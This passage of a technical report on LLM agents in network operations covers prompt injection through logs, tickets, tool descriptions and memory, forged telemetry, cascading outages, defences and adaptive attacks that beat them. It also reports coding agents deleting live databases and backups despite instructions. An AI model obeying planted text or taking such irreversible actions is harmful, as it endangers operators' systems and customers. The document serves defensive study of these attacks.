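Device names get less attention as a way to plant text. Network equipment sends its name and description to its neighbours, and laptops commonly send a name set on the laptop itself when they request an address. An agent that lists the hosts behind R1 reads these names alongside those the network team assigned. None of the tests described in this section planted text in device names, so there is no success rate to report.

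A model reads a tool's description to decide when to call it, so the tool's developer can use the description to influence the agent. In *Log-To-Leak* (2026), the attacker publishes two MCP tools. One tool's description contains an instruction to call the other, a logging tool, just before answering the user. That call sends the attacker the user's request, the name of the MCP server, the server's reply and the answer the agent is preparing. The attack is designed not to disrupt the user's task, so the user has little reason to suspect it. If this happened during work on EDGE-IN, the attacker could learn the management host's address without the agent changing anything on R1.

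An agent's own notes can carry an attack from one task to the next. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a web agent that read a manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites. The paper also cites tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the caveats about how far to trust its source. A note that "a commenter claims 198.51.100.0/24 is approved" could thus become "198.51.100.0/24 is approved", and the next agent to work on R1 would have no reason to doubt it.

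### Orders, false authority and poisoned runbooks

The crudest attack is an order to ignore the rules and apply a change. Shayoni and colleagues found that when nothing checked their tool calls, small models acted unsafely in 67.5% of cases with blunt instructions, 97.5% of cases with a plausible claim of authority, and 82.5% of cases overall.

Larger models seem to resist direct orders better. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tried ten standard injection phrases on an agent running GPT-4o, and none of them worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of the runs and ignored it in most of the others. Direct orders also failed in the log-analysis experiments of *Poisoning the Watchtower*, where giving the model a false role to play was the most effective way to make it misclassify an event. The model was much easier to mislead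 when it summarised logs than when it classified events or suggested repairs. This matters for operators who treat summaries as the safe, read-only use of an agent, because an engineer or another agent may act on the summary.

An attacker can use a false claim of authority without telling the agent to break its rules. If the agent's instructions require approval, the attacker writes that someone has approved the change. Shayoni and colleagues' versions of this attack include a manager's approval, an emergency authorisation, a vendor advisory that demands immediate action, a security exception, and a fake approval from the ticketing system. Staff write similar things every day, and some of them are true, so the agent can't tell from the wording which claims are true. It has to look for the approval in a record that whoever wrote the claim can't edit.

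Source labels inside the text are no more reliable. Shah and Kathrotia describe a replay of old agent runs in which one planted line defeated a simple check of the text's source in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The label has to come from the software that made the tool call, because that software has its own record of which tool returned the text.

The agent looks up procedures in runbooks, so if an attacker has poisoned one, the agent may retrieve the attacker's text itself. For example, an attacker could edit the page on slow websites to say that the usual fix is to permit a monitoring company at 198.51.100.0/24. The edit may go unnoticed for months until a matching ticket arrives. Shah and Kathrotia cite work showing that an attacker with access to a shared document store can tie a poisoned entry to a particular phrase without reducing accuracy on other requests.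 Routine testing would probably miss such an entry.

### Documents that stall the response

An attacker may also want the agent to do nothing. Bilal and colleagues describe "jamming", in which planted documents make a model refuse to continue, sometimes repeatedly. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* notes that this can delay incident response just when it is needed.

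Suppose 203.0.113.7 is overloading the web server, and its requests contain text that the model will not process. The agent refuses to continue each time it fetches the server's log, so 203.0.113.7 remains unblocked. Software that stops unauthorised changes doesn't help, because the agent never proposes one.

Jamming also limits how strict other defences can be. If an agent stops work whenever it sees suspicious text, an attacker can halt it at will by supplying some. Bilal and colleagues therefore suggest a limit on refusals and a reduced mode in which the agent can keep working safely. They also recommend that tests report how often refusals halt the work and how long the agent takes to do something useful.

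### An attack through error logs

Pasquini and colleagues designed their main attack to get past models that recognise blunt orders. They posted the work in August 2025 and published it at USENIX Security 2026, an academic security conference. The agents they attacked manage web applications rather than routers, but they do much the same job: respond to an alert, read the telemetry, find a cause, and propose or carry out a repair.

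The attacker in their study is an outsider who can use only the application's public interface. The attacker doesn't know which model the agent runs on, which requests the application logs, or whether a human approves repairs. The attacker wants the agent to choose a repair that weakens the system but looks ordinary in case someone reviews it. The defenders don't expect this kind of attack, though the researchers also tested it against existing injection detectors.

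The attack has four steps, which a tool called AIOpsDoom largely automates:

1. A crawler explores the application and lists the pages and forms that accept input.
2. A fuzzer, a program that sends malformed requests, puts the attacker's text into every field it can safely change. It also asks for pages that do not exist, since applications tend to log errors in detail.
3. The errors set off an alert, and the alert starts the agent.
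4. The agent reads the logs, finds the attacker's text among errors that really happened, and adopts it as the diagnosis.

The text gives a plausible cause for the errors and then a matching repair. It doesn't ask the agent to abandon its task. Instead it offers a quick way to finish it, which is why Pasquini and colleagues call the method "adversarial reward-hacking". (Reward hacking is the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that satisfy a goal without achieving what its designers wanted.)

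In one demonstration, the agent was investigating a rise in missing-page errors on a social network. It repeated the false cause from the log and recommended installing software from a source the attacker had named. It also added the web server's exact version number, which the attacker had not supplied. Details like this could persuade a human reviewer that the agent had investigated properly.

The full test covered three applications, two models, three harmful repairs and two agent designs, ReAct and Flash. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Flash also supervises its own workflow and draws on past failures. Pasquini and colleagues ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 runs.

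| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Social network / online shop / hotel booking | 97% / 92% / 82% |
| ReAct / Flash | 91% / 89% |
| GPT-4o / GPT-4.1 | 96% / 84% |
| Add a malicious software source / weaken a setting / downgrade to a vulnerable version | 88% / 88% / 93% |

The average success rate was 90%. An attack counted as successful if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's, so the figure measures bad recommendations, not completed break-ins. Another language model judged whether the repairs matched. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

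The hotel application was the hardest to attack because outsiders' text reached its telemetry only through URLs, and URL encoding garbled it. GPT-4.1 resisted attacks more often than GPT-4o, apparently because it was better at detecting that repair advice didn't belong in a log entry. Even so, 82.2% of the attacks on Flash agents running GPT-4.1 succeeded. When those agents started on a schedule instead of in response to an alert, the attack still worked in 11 of 15 runs.

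Both models are now old. The difference between them suggests that newer models would do better, but the study can't show by how much, and an attacker who fails can try again. The injection detectors helped little. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the planted text, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, flagged 15%.

The same method could put line 15 into EDGE-IN without a false approval. A visitor could request missing pages from the web server, using URLs that contain the claim that R1 causes the errors by blocking 198.51.100.0/24. The agent might then propose the permit line as its own repair.

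*LogJack* tests attacks through logs in Amazon's cloud on agents that can run shell commands. Its 42 test items include 26 attacks, six attempts to make the agent run an attacker's code, and ten controls. The items are spread across application logs, error reports, build output and other records. Real agents may have more limited tools, in which case the results are an upper bound on the harm.

### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

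Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. It relies on most log entries following fixed templates, and it assumes that an agent can usually repair a fault without seeing exactly what a visitor typed.

The defender first runs the attack's crawler and fuzzer on their own application, with a harmless marker in place of the attacker's text. Outsiders can fill any log field where the marker appears. A language model then writes patterns that pick out those fields, and software checks that the patterns work. No attacker is involved at this stage, so no one can plant text to mislead the model. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns.

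When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels. A log entry might change like this:

```
before: page "[text chosen by the visitor]" not found, client 203.0.113.7
after:  page "Path#16" not found, client 203.0.113.7
```

The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one page or one username accounts for most of the errors. The original log stays intact for human engineers.

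None of the attacks worked with AIOpsShield in place, but these were the same attacks as before. The tests did not include an attacker who knows about the sanitiser and searches for fields it missed.

To test whether the sanitiser made the agent less effective, Pasquini and colleagues gave a Flash agent 12 repair and diagnosis tasks with no attack under way, and ran each task three times. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the sanitiser and 17 with it. They consider the difference insignificant, which is fair, but the test was small. The agent failed every run of five of the tasks even without the sanitiser, so only the other seven could have revealed a loss. Visitors' input also does little to explain the faults tested, such as a wrong port number or a missing database user. If an unusual search term were crashing the website, the sanitiser would hide that term, the most useful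 clue, from the agent.

The defence also needs some upkeep. Pasquini and colleagues recommend checking the patterns by hand, and a software update that introduces new log messages would presumably require another scan. AIOpsShield can miss a field that the scan never reached or a log entry with no regular structure, and it does not cover other inputs, such as a malicious tool. The same approach could not work for tickets, chat and runbooks, where the free text is the information the agent needs, so the comment claiming approval for 198.51.100.0/24 would reach the agent unchanged.

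### False measurements without instructions

AIOpsShield leaves alone any field that outsiders can influence but can't fill with words, such as a packet's source address. An attacker can do harm with these fields alone. Suppose someone floods the web server with packets that carry forged source addresses from 192.0.2.0/24, the administrators' block. R1's traffic records correctly show the addresses on the packets, but the packets came from somewhere else. An agent could reasonably conclude that machines in 192.0.2.0/24 are attacking the server, and add a line to stop them:

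```
 3 deny ip 192.0.2.0 0.0.0.255 any
```

This line locks the administrators out of 10.20.0.11. It also stops the flood from reaching the server, so the repair appears to have worked.

Defences that detect or remove planted commands can't help here, because the records contain only addresses, ports and counts, all of the expected type. The harmful command first appears in the agent's own reasoning, which is sensible given the evidence. Training a model to ignore instructions in logs would make no difference, and a more capable model might reach the same conclusion faster.

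An attacker who controls a device can falsify much more. Bilal and colleagues warn that compromised devices can inject misleading logs, counters or protocol events. For example, a compromised router could report that a healthy link is failing, and the agent might then move traffic to a path where the attacker can watch it.

Little direct evidence shows how often this works on language-model agents. Bilal and colleagues cite the AIOpsDoom experiments as a direct test of telemetry manipulation, but the text planted in those experiments included a written repair. Pasquini and colleagues cite earlier studies of network-defence agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The attackers in those studies influenced the agents by altering signals such as logs and alerts, but they already had privileged access to the system, which forging a source address does not require.

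One partial safeguard is to compare several kinds of telemetry. Bilal and colleagues propose summarising the metrics, the traces (records of a request's path through a system) and the logs as φₘ, φₜ and φₗ, and calculating a measure d of how far they disagree:

Consistent = 1 if d(φₘ, φₜ, φₗ) ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The operator sets the threshold δ using data from normal operation. When the sources differ by more than δ, the agent has to seek confirmation or work with less authority. This would help against an attacker who can falsify only one source. But Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that sources can agree and all be wrong. In the forged flood, R1's counters and traffic records would match because the packets did arrive.

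A better comparison is with the web server's record of completed requests. The server sends its replies to the forged addresses, so the attacker never receives them and generally can't complete a connection. The server would show thousands of connection attempts from 192.0.2.0/24 but hardly any completed requests, which suggests that the addresses are forged. An agent might not make this comparison on its own, so an engineer would have to build it in before the attack.

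## How one wrong change spreads

In the forged-flood example, the agent added a line to EDGE-IN that locked the administrators out of R1. The effects of a wrong change on one router can spread in two ways. Other agents may read the first agent's reasons in tickets and shared notes and repeat the mistake elsewhere. Routers also exchange routes and traffic, so a change on one can disrupt others that no agent has touched.

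### Conclusions that return as evidence

Suppose the agent closes its ticket with the note "192.0.2.0/24 is attacking the web server, blocked on R1". A second agent, which manages the company's branch firewalls, reads the note and blocks the same addresses at every branch. It also writes "192.0.2.0/24 is a known attacker" in the memory that all the company's agents share. When the first agent next investigates, it finds a ticket and a memory entry that support its diagnosis, but both come from its own guess.

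This can distort the agent's judgement. Say the agent starts with a 20% suspicion that the block is hostile, which is odds of 1 to 4. The flood records are four times as likely if the block is hostile as if it isn't, so they raise the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the agent then counts the second agent's ticket as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. Counting the memory entry as well raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. The right figure is still 50%, because the ticket and the memory entry add no new information about the network.

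An agent can avoid this double counting only if each note records where its claim came from, and agents' memory systems often lose that information. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed from such losses. Agents also lose information on long tasks, when they summarise their history to fit the model's context window. In one set of tests, these summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. A summary could omit the instruction "confirm with the security team before blocking anyone" but still record the block.

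Corrections may not spread as far as the original error. If an engineer deletes the bad line from R1, the branch firewalls still block the administrators and the shared memory still lists them as attackers. Shah and Kathrotia cite a comparison in which memories that only add entries did worse than no memory once the facts reversed. Systems that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate.

Faults appear to spread more in longer chains of agents, judging by tests in which researchers introduced them deliberately. In these tests, agents that blindly retried a failed step repeated the same error. Most of the measurements Shah and Kathrotia collect come from coding agents and text tools, so rates in network operations could differ.

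### Repairs that cause the next alert

An agent can also mistake the effects of its own change for a new fault. After the bad line goes into EDGE-IN, the administrators keep trying to log in to 10.20.0.11, and R1 drops and counts every attempt. The agent already considers their addresses hostile, so it takes the repeated connections to the login port for password guessing. It deletes line 20, the rule that lets the administrators in, so an engineer who later removes the first mistake will still be locked out.

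A similar loop can start when an agent checks its fix too early. Routes take a while to settle after a change, so the agent will still see the old fault and may apply a second fix on top of the first. Listing the agent's own recent changes beside every new alert would help with both problems, though the agent could still misread the list.

Loops can also form between control programs with different goals. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) describes two programs in a mobile network, one designed to save energy and the other to make the most of the available radio spectrum. Each undermines the other, and the network may swing between states as a result. These programs use narrow predictive models instead of LLMs, but two LLM agents with conflicting instructions could cause the same problem.

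### From one router to the others

EDGE-IN filters packets arriving at R1, so a mistake in it affects only traffic that passes through R1. Even Error B, the replacement list that shut out customers and administrators, would not change the other routers' routes.

A route filter is more dangerous to get wrong. It controls which routes a router accepts from its neighbours or passes on to them. If an agent deletes the filter on R1, neighbouring routers may receive routes they should not have, use them and pass them along. The agent could therefore break routers it has no credentials for.

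Overload is another way for a fault to spread. Suppose N gateways share traffic equally, each running at a fraction u of its capacity. If k of them fail and the rest take over their traffic, the load on each survivor is

u × N / (N − k)

With ten gateways at 80% of capacity, one failure raises the load on the others to 89%, two raise it to 100%, and three raise it to 114%. If overloaded gateways fail, the remaining seven will soon fail too.

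Microsoft's outage in mid-November 2026 developed in a similar way, according to preliminary findings reported in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). A software defect had gone unnoticed in the company's networking gateway servers since July. About 14% of server capacity was already unavailable for an unrelated reason when a routine failover sent extra traffic through the gateway. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others, until more than 80% were unresponsive. Full recovery took over 24 hours.

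In the same week, faulty traffic from one or two sites helped halt flight departures across the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said its older telecommunications equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Investigators pointed to two possible sites, one of which was getting a new router. Blocking both helped stabilise the network, but the FAA had not yet established the root cause.

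### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide. Facebook (2021) explained that its engineers had been doing routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. One of them ran a command meant to assess available backbone capacity, but it took down every backbone connection. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

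The command was meant to read information, but it had the effect of a high-impact write on every data centre at once. Operators who sort an agent's tools by their purpose rather than by what they can do could give a "read-only" agent a command like this. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, Facebook declined to add to its blog post, so outsiders can't judge whether a second check would have caught the error.

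An automatic safety measure then made the outage worse. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021) reprints the company's explanation. Smaller Facebook sites run DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses and announce their own location to the internet through BGP. If a DNS server can't reach the data centres, it withdraws its announcement, because the failure is treated as a sign that its own connection is faulty. With the backbone down, the servers withdrew their announcements, so nobody could find them even though they were still working.

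ThousandEyes' *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week* notes that such withdrawals are useful when a few sites fail, because users' requests then go to the next closest site. But they are disastrous when every site fails together. A network agent that isolates any device it considers unhealthy could cause the same problem if one fault made every device look unhealthy.

The engineers could not repair the network remotely. Facebook said that its normal access and its out-of-band network, a separate connection kept for emergencies, were both down, according to a post on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list (NANOG, 2021). The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools for investigating outages. Technicians had to work inside the data centres, and security procedures delayed their entry.

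Even then, Facebook could not switch everything back on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have endangered systems from electrical equipment to caches. The outage lasted more than five hours, according to Data Center Frontier.

### Rogers, July 2022

Nine months later, a deleted filter took down the network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies. More than 12 million customers lost service. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for Canada's telecommunications regulator, reconstructs the events.

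Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network, which carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic. While tidying the configuration of the distribution routers, which feed traffic into the core, staff deleted a filter that limited which routes passed from BGP into OSPF. Rogers used BGP to exchange routes with other networks and OSPF to share routes within its own. Without the filter, the distribution routers copied full BGP routing tables into OSPF, which delivered them to the core. The core routers ran out of memory and processing power and crashed. A limit on the number of routes they accepted could have prevented the failure, but Rogers had not set one.

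| Time (EDT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 4:43 | Rogers deletes the filter from the first distribution router |
| Within two minutes | Core gateways begin to fail |
| 4:58 | The flood of routes has overwhelmed all the core routers |
| 6:00 | Rogers tells two competitors about the outage and warns them of possible cyberattacks |
| 8:39 | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 9-1-1 emergency network |
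| About 14 hours into the outage | Engineers identify the cause |
| 20:32 | Some subscribers have service again |
| 9 July, 7:00 | The outage ends, 26 hours after it began |

The core failed in minutes, but engineers needed most of a day to find the cause. Rogers' management network ran over the core that had crashed, so they couldn't reach the routers or, at first, read their error logs. Many also relied on Rogers phones, and the company had to send competitors' SIM cards to its sites so that staff could talk to each other. An agent would also have lost its telemetry and its connection to the routers, and it might have lost access to its model if that ran in an outside cloud.

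Rogers had also made several changes in the same maintenance window, and two of them looked like possible causes. Engineers first concentrated on the core routers, where the symptoms appeared, but the fault was in the distribution routers. An agent that makes many small changes in quick succession would make it similarly hard to tell which one to undo. Rogers had not configured automatic rollback on either group of routers, though Xona Partners was unsure whether this would have helped on the distribution routers.

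Rogers' radio masts stayed on when the shared core failed, so many phones remained attached to them and did not switch automatically to another company's network for emergency calls. These customers might have been better able to reach 9-1-1 if the radio network had failed completely.

Perhaps the most relevant finding for agents is how Rogers assessed risk. It rated the first change in the upgrade as high risk and later ones as medium. By the sixth phase, its scoring algorithm had lowered the rating to low because the earlier changes had gone well, which let staff skip laboratory tests, additional scrutiny and higher levels of approval. A hundred correct edits to access lists are poor evidence that an agent can safely delete a route filter, but operators may be tempted to supervise the agent less after such a run.

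Rogers later added safeguards against floods of routes and built a separate management network. In a July 2026 letter listed on the CRTC's *General Information* page, the company said it had put in place every measure Xona Partners recommended.

### Agents that damaged live systems

Neither outage involved a language model. The best-known cases of agents damaging live systems mostly involve databases and files. In July 2025, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that the programming platform Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database even though he had told it not to make any changes.

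A similar case followed in April 2026 at the company PocketOS. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor deleted the company's database in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* adds that the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, hit an obstacle and treated deleting a storage volume as the only way forward. The backups were deleted too, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* from RIAMO. The agent had safety instructions, but its permissions still allowed it to delete data.

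The case closest to network operations happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. RIAMO reports that an internal agent disabled part of a working environment and left a service unavailable for about 13 hours. Press reports in February 2026 linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Amazon objected that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access permissions, and not AI. The two accounts are compatible, since overly broad permissions may have let the agent carry out its own damaging decision.

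Responsibility is also disputed in a case from October 2026. Sources quoted in the Swedish press said an agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". The backup system also failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage.

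Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. RIAMO reports that Cyera reviewed 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. It gives 137 cases with actual damage, 65 of which involved deleted data, but does not explain why this figure differs from the 188. In nearly all of the cases, the agent could use a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. Cyera sells security software for AI agents, so independent researchers should check both the count and the estimate.

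### The lack of reported network outages

No public report up to mid-November 2026 appears to attribute a network outage to a language-model agent. The AWS interruption comes closest, but it affected a cloud service and Amazon disputes the cause. The outages of November 2026 raised suspicions. *Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) considers a coordinated attack, faster software changes and a long-overlooked weakness as explanations. Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI agents, and the head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence" of an AI-related cause.

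The lack of reports of agents disabling large networks probably means that this isn't happening regularly, but it is weak evidence that agents are safe, partly because few published agents have write access to a network. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes action without human intervention as a longer-term ambition for telecom operators.

Operators also disclose little about the causes of outages. Facebook never disclosed its faulty command, and the public version of the Rogers report is heavily redacted. Operators themselves may struggle to find the cause. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs in which the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. If an agent uses an engineer's account, the router's log may show only that engineer's name.

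Even if agents had never caused an outage, estimating the risk would require knowing how many changes they had made. When an event has not occurred in n independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% confidence range for its probability at about 3/n. If agents had made 10,000 changes without an outage, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. On a network that changes once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, that rate would mean two or three outages a year. Without a public count of the changes agents have made, outsiders can't calculate even this rough limit.

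### One protocol from the mast to the core

A mobile network has three main parts: the radio network of masts that phones connect to, the transport network that carries their traffic, and the core that manages subscribers and connects them to the internet. Traditionally, a separate system has run each part. Gajjar and Shah argue for a central language-model agent that coordinates all three. It would use TeleMCP, a telecom version of the Model Context Protocol, to exchange information with every part in a common format.

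The case for a central agent is that a fault in one part of the network can cause problems in another. Packet loss at a mast may come from a routing loop elsewhere, which a program with only radio measurements can't diagnose. A central agent could compare radio and routing data, and could also stop the energy-saving and spectrum programs from working against each other.

The same reach could help an attacker. Suppose planted text enters through a log at a single radio site. An agent with tools only for the radio network could do limited harm directly, but a central agent with write access everywhere might change routes in the core. In Gajjar and Shah's proposed design, language models also set the goals and limits of faster controllers that decide in milliseconds. One bad instruction could therefore affect many later decisions, each of which looks normal alone.

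This is an argument, not a measurement. Gajjar and Shah call for research into protecting such systems from prompt injection. Their experiment measured how much text the model had to process, which TeleMCP cut by about 81% compared with a basic MCP setup. It did not test how far an attack could travel.

The protocol itself may not be the problem. An operator can use one format throughout the network and still give each agent tools for only one part. A common protocol might make it easier to log and check every call in the same way. Even separate agents can pass a false conclusion to each other in a ticket. The danger is probably greatest where one agent both reads logs from the masts and holds write credentials for the core.

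## Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

An agent that ignores the false approval in its ticket will not propose line 15, the rule that opens every host behind R1 to 198.51.100.0/24. Several defences try to stop the attack before the model drafts a command. Most help the model recognise text it should not obey. Others limit what outside text can influence, in case the model fails to do so. False measurements need separate checks.

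### Markers, reminders, training and filters

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, changes only the prompt. It uses special markers to separate the operator's request from the text of the ticket, and tells the model to treat the ticket text as data. Nothing enforces this separation, so the defence fails whenever the model follows instructions in the ticket anyway. An attacker can also imitate the marker so that the rest of a comment looks like the operator's own text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend scanning retrieved text for such imitations.

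They also warn that models tend to follow whatever comes last in a prompt, which is often the output of a tool. A reminder puts trusted text there instead. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the operator's request after the ticket, so the instruction to block 203.0.113.7 appears both before and after the stranger's comment. Self-Reminder, which researchers designed to stop users from persuading chatbots to break their rules, surrounds the input with instructions to behave responsibly. Reminders do little against text presented as part of the task, such as the false approval requesting the contractor's access in the same change.

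Developers train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's second and whatever tools return last. The training examples contain conflicting instructions, such as a request to summarise a ticket and an order inside the ticket to open a port, and the model is rewarded for following the higher-ranked source. The trained model gives planted text less weight without any special prompt. It can still mistake planted text for a message from a higher-ranked source, or fail to recognise a trick that its training did not include.

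An input classifier is a separate and usually much smaller model that labels each comment or log entry safe or unsafe before the agent reads it. Other software then discards the entries labeled unsafe. The classifier can fail by missing an attack, as the detectors in Pasquini and colleagues' tests did. It can also catch the attack but cause the whole ticket to be discarded, including the address the agent was supposed to block, which would serve an attacker who only wants to delay the response. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test in which an agent protected by the classifier PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack.

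Zhang and colleagues suggest a cruder filter that checks only the form of the data, flagging tool output with unexpected fields, wrong data types or oversized strings. This would catch a sentence in R1's packet counter, where only a number belongs, but could miss an injected instruction in a ticket comment, where sentences are expected.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks and still fail against someone who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to extract forbidden answers. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly tried a text on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the text. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defences by hand.

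Against the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching held the success rate to as little as 1%. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had reported 2%. Attacks that adapted to the defences did far better:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Reminder | Above 95% |
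| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the operator's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool output. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text. Attackers who knew about this check added a condition to their text so that the model would not make the planted call when it was only summarising.

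The rates come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they show that low scores on standard attacks were poor evidence of security. Many of the successful texts did not look hostile. One common kind presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish its own task. On the R1 ticket, such a text might read like a rule of the company's change process. A classifier strict enough to flag it would probably flag real rules too.

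Nasr and colleagues' attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the attacks on classifiers, their program saw the classifier's confidence score after every try. A stranger commenting on R1's ticket may lack these advantages and might never learn whether the agent acted. However, anyone can rent a commercial model or download an open classifier, practise in private, and plant only the text that worked. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful as one layer of defence, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

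Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it more resistant to new ones. Help Net Security describes a study in which researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH used two automated tools to attack the same small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. After the model was retrained on the larger collection, the most effective unseen attack succeeded in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 after retraining on the smaller one. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection mostly added more versions of the same attacks.

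PIPETTE rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (64.95% against 61.86%), so it had not simply learned to refuse.

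### Injection resistance of the newest models

AI companies now publish prompt-injection test results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. An attacker can usually try more than once, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The tests came from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems.

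The figures for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, are much lower. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces this comparison:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |

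Gray Swan has since tested newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models did slightly worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model whose weights anyone can download, did worst at 94.3%. These results may not be comparable with the July figures, since Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to version 2.0 of the injection benchmark. The gap between open and closed models matters for network operators, who may want to run a model locally to keep configurations private. The agents in the optical-network field trials ran on local open-source models.

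Results also depend heavily on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, a result from Anthropic's own software. None of these tasks closely resembles reading tickets and router logs, so an operator can't assume any of the rates would hold for R1.

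Repeated attempts are also less independent than they might seem. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Attacks apparently almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others, so an attacker may do better by switching targets than by persisting. At a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, someone who tried 15 times at each of 1,000 companies would succeed at about 20 of them, if the companies' agents resembled the test scenarios.

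OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its models before release, partly because its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. Better attackers should produce more informative tests and probably better models. But even if only 2% of attacks succeed, the operator of R1 needs to know what happens when one does.

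### Taking the plan from the trusted request alone

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does not depend on the model noticing an attack. It gives planning and reading to two separate models and has ordinary software enforce the separation. For the ticket about 203.0.113.7, it would work roughly like this:

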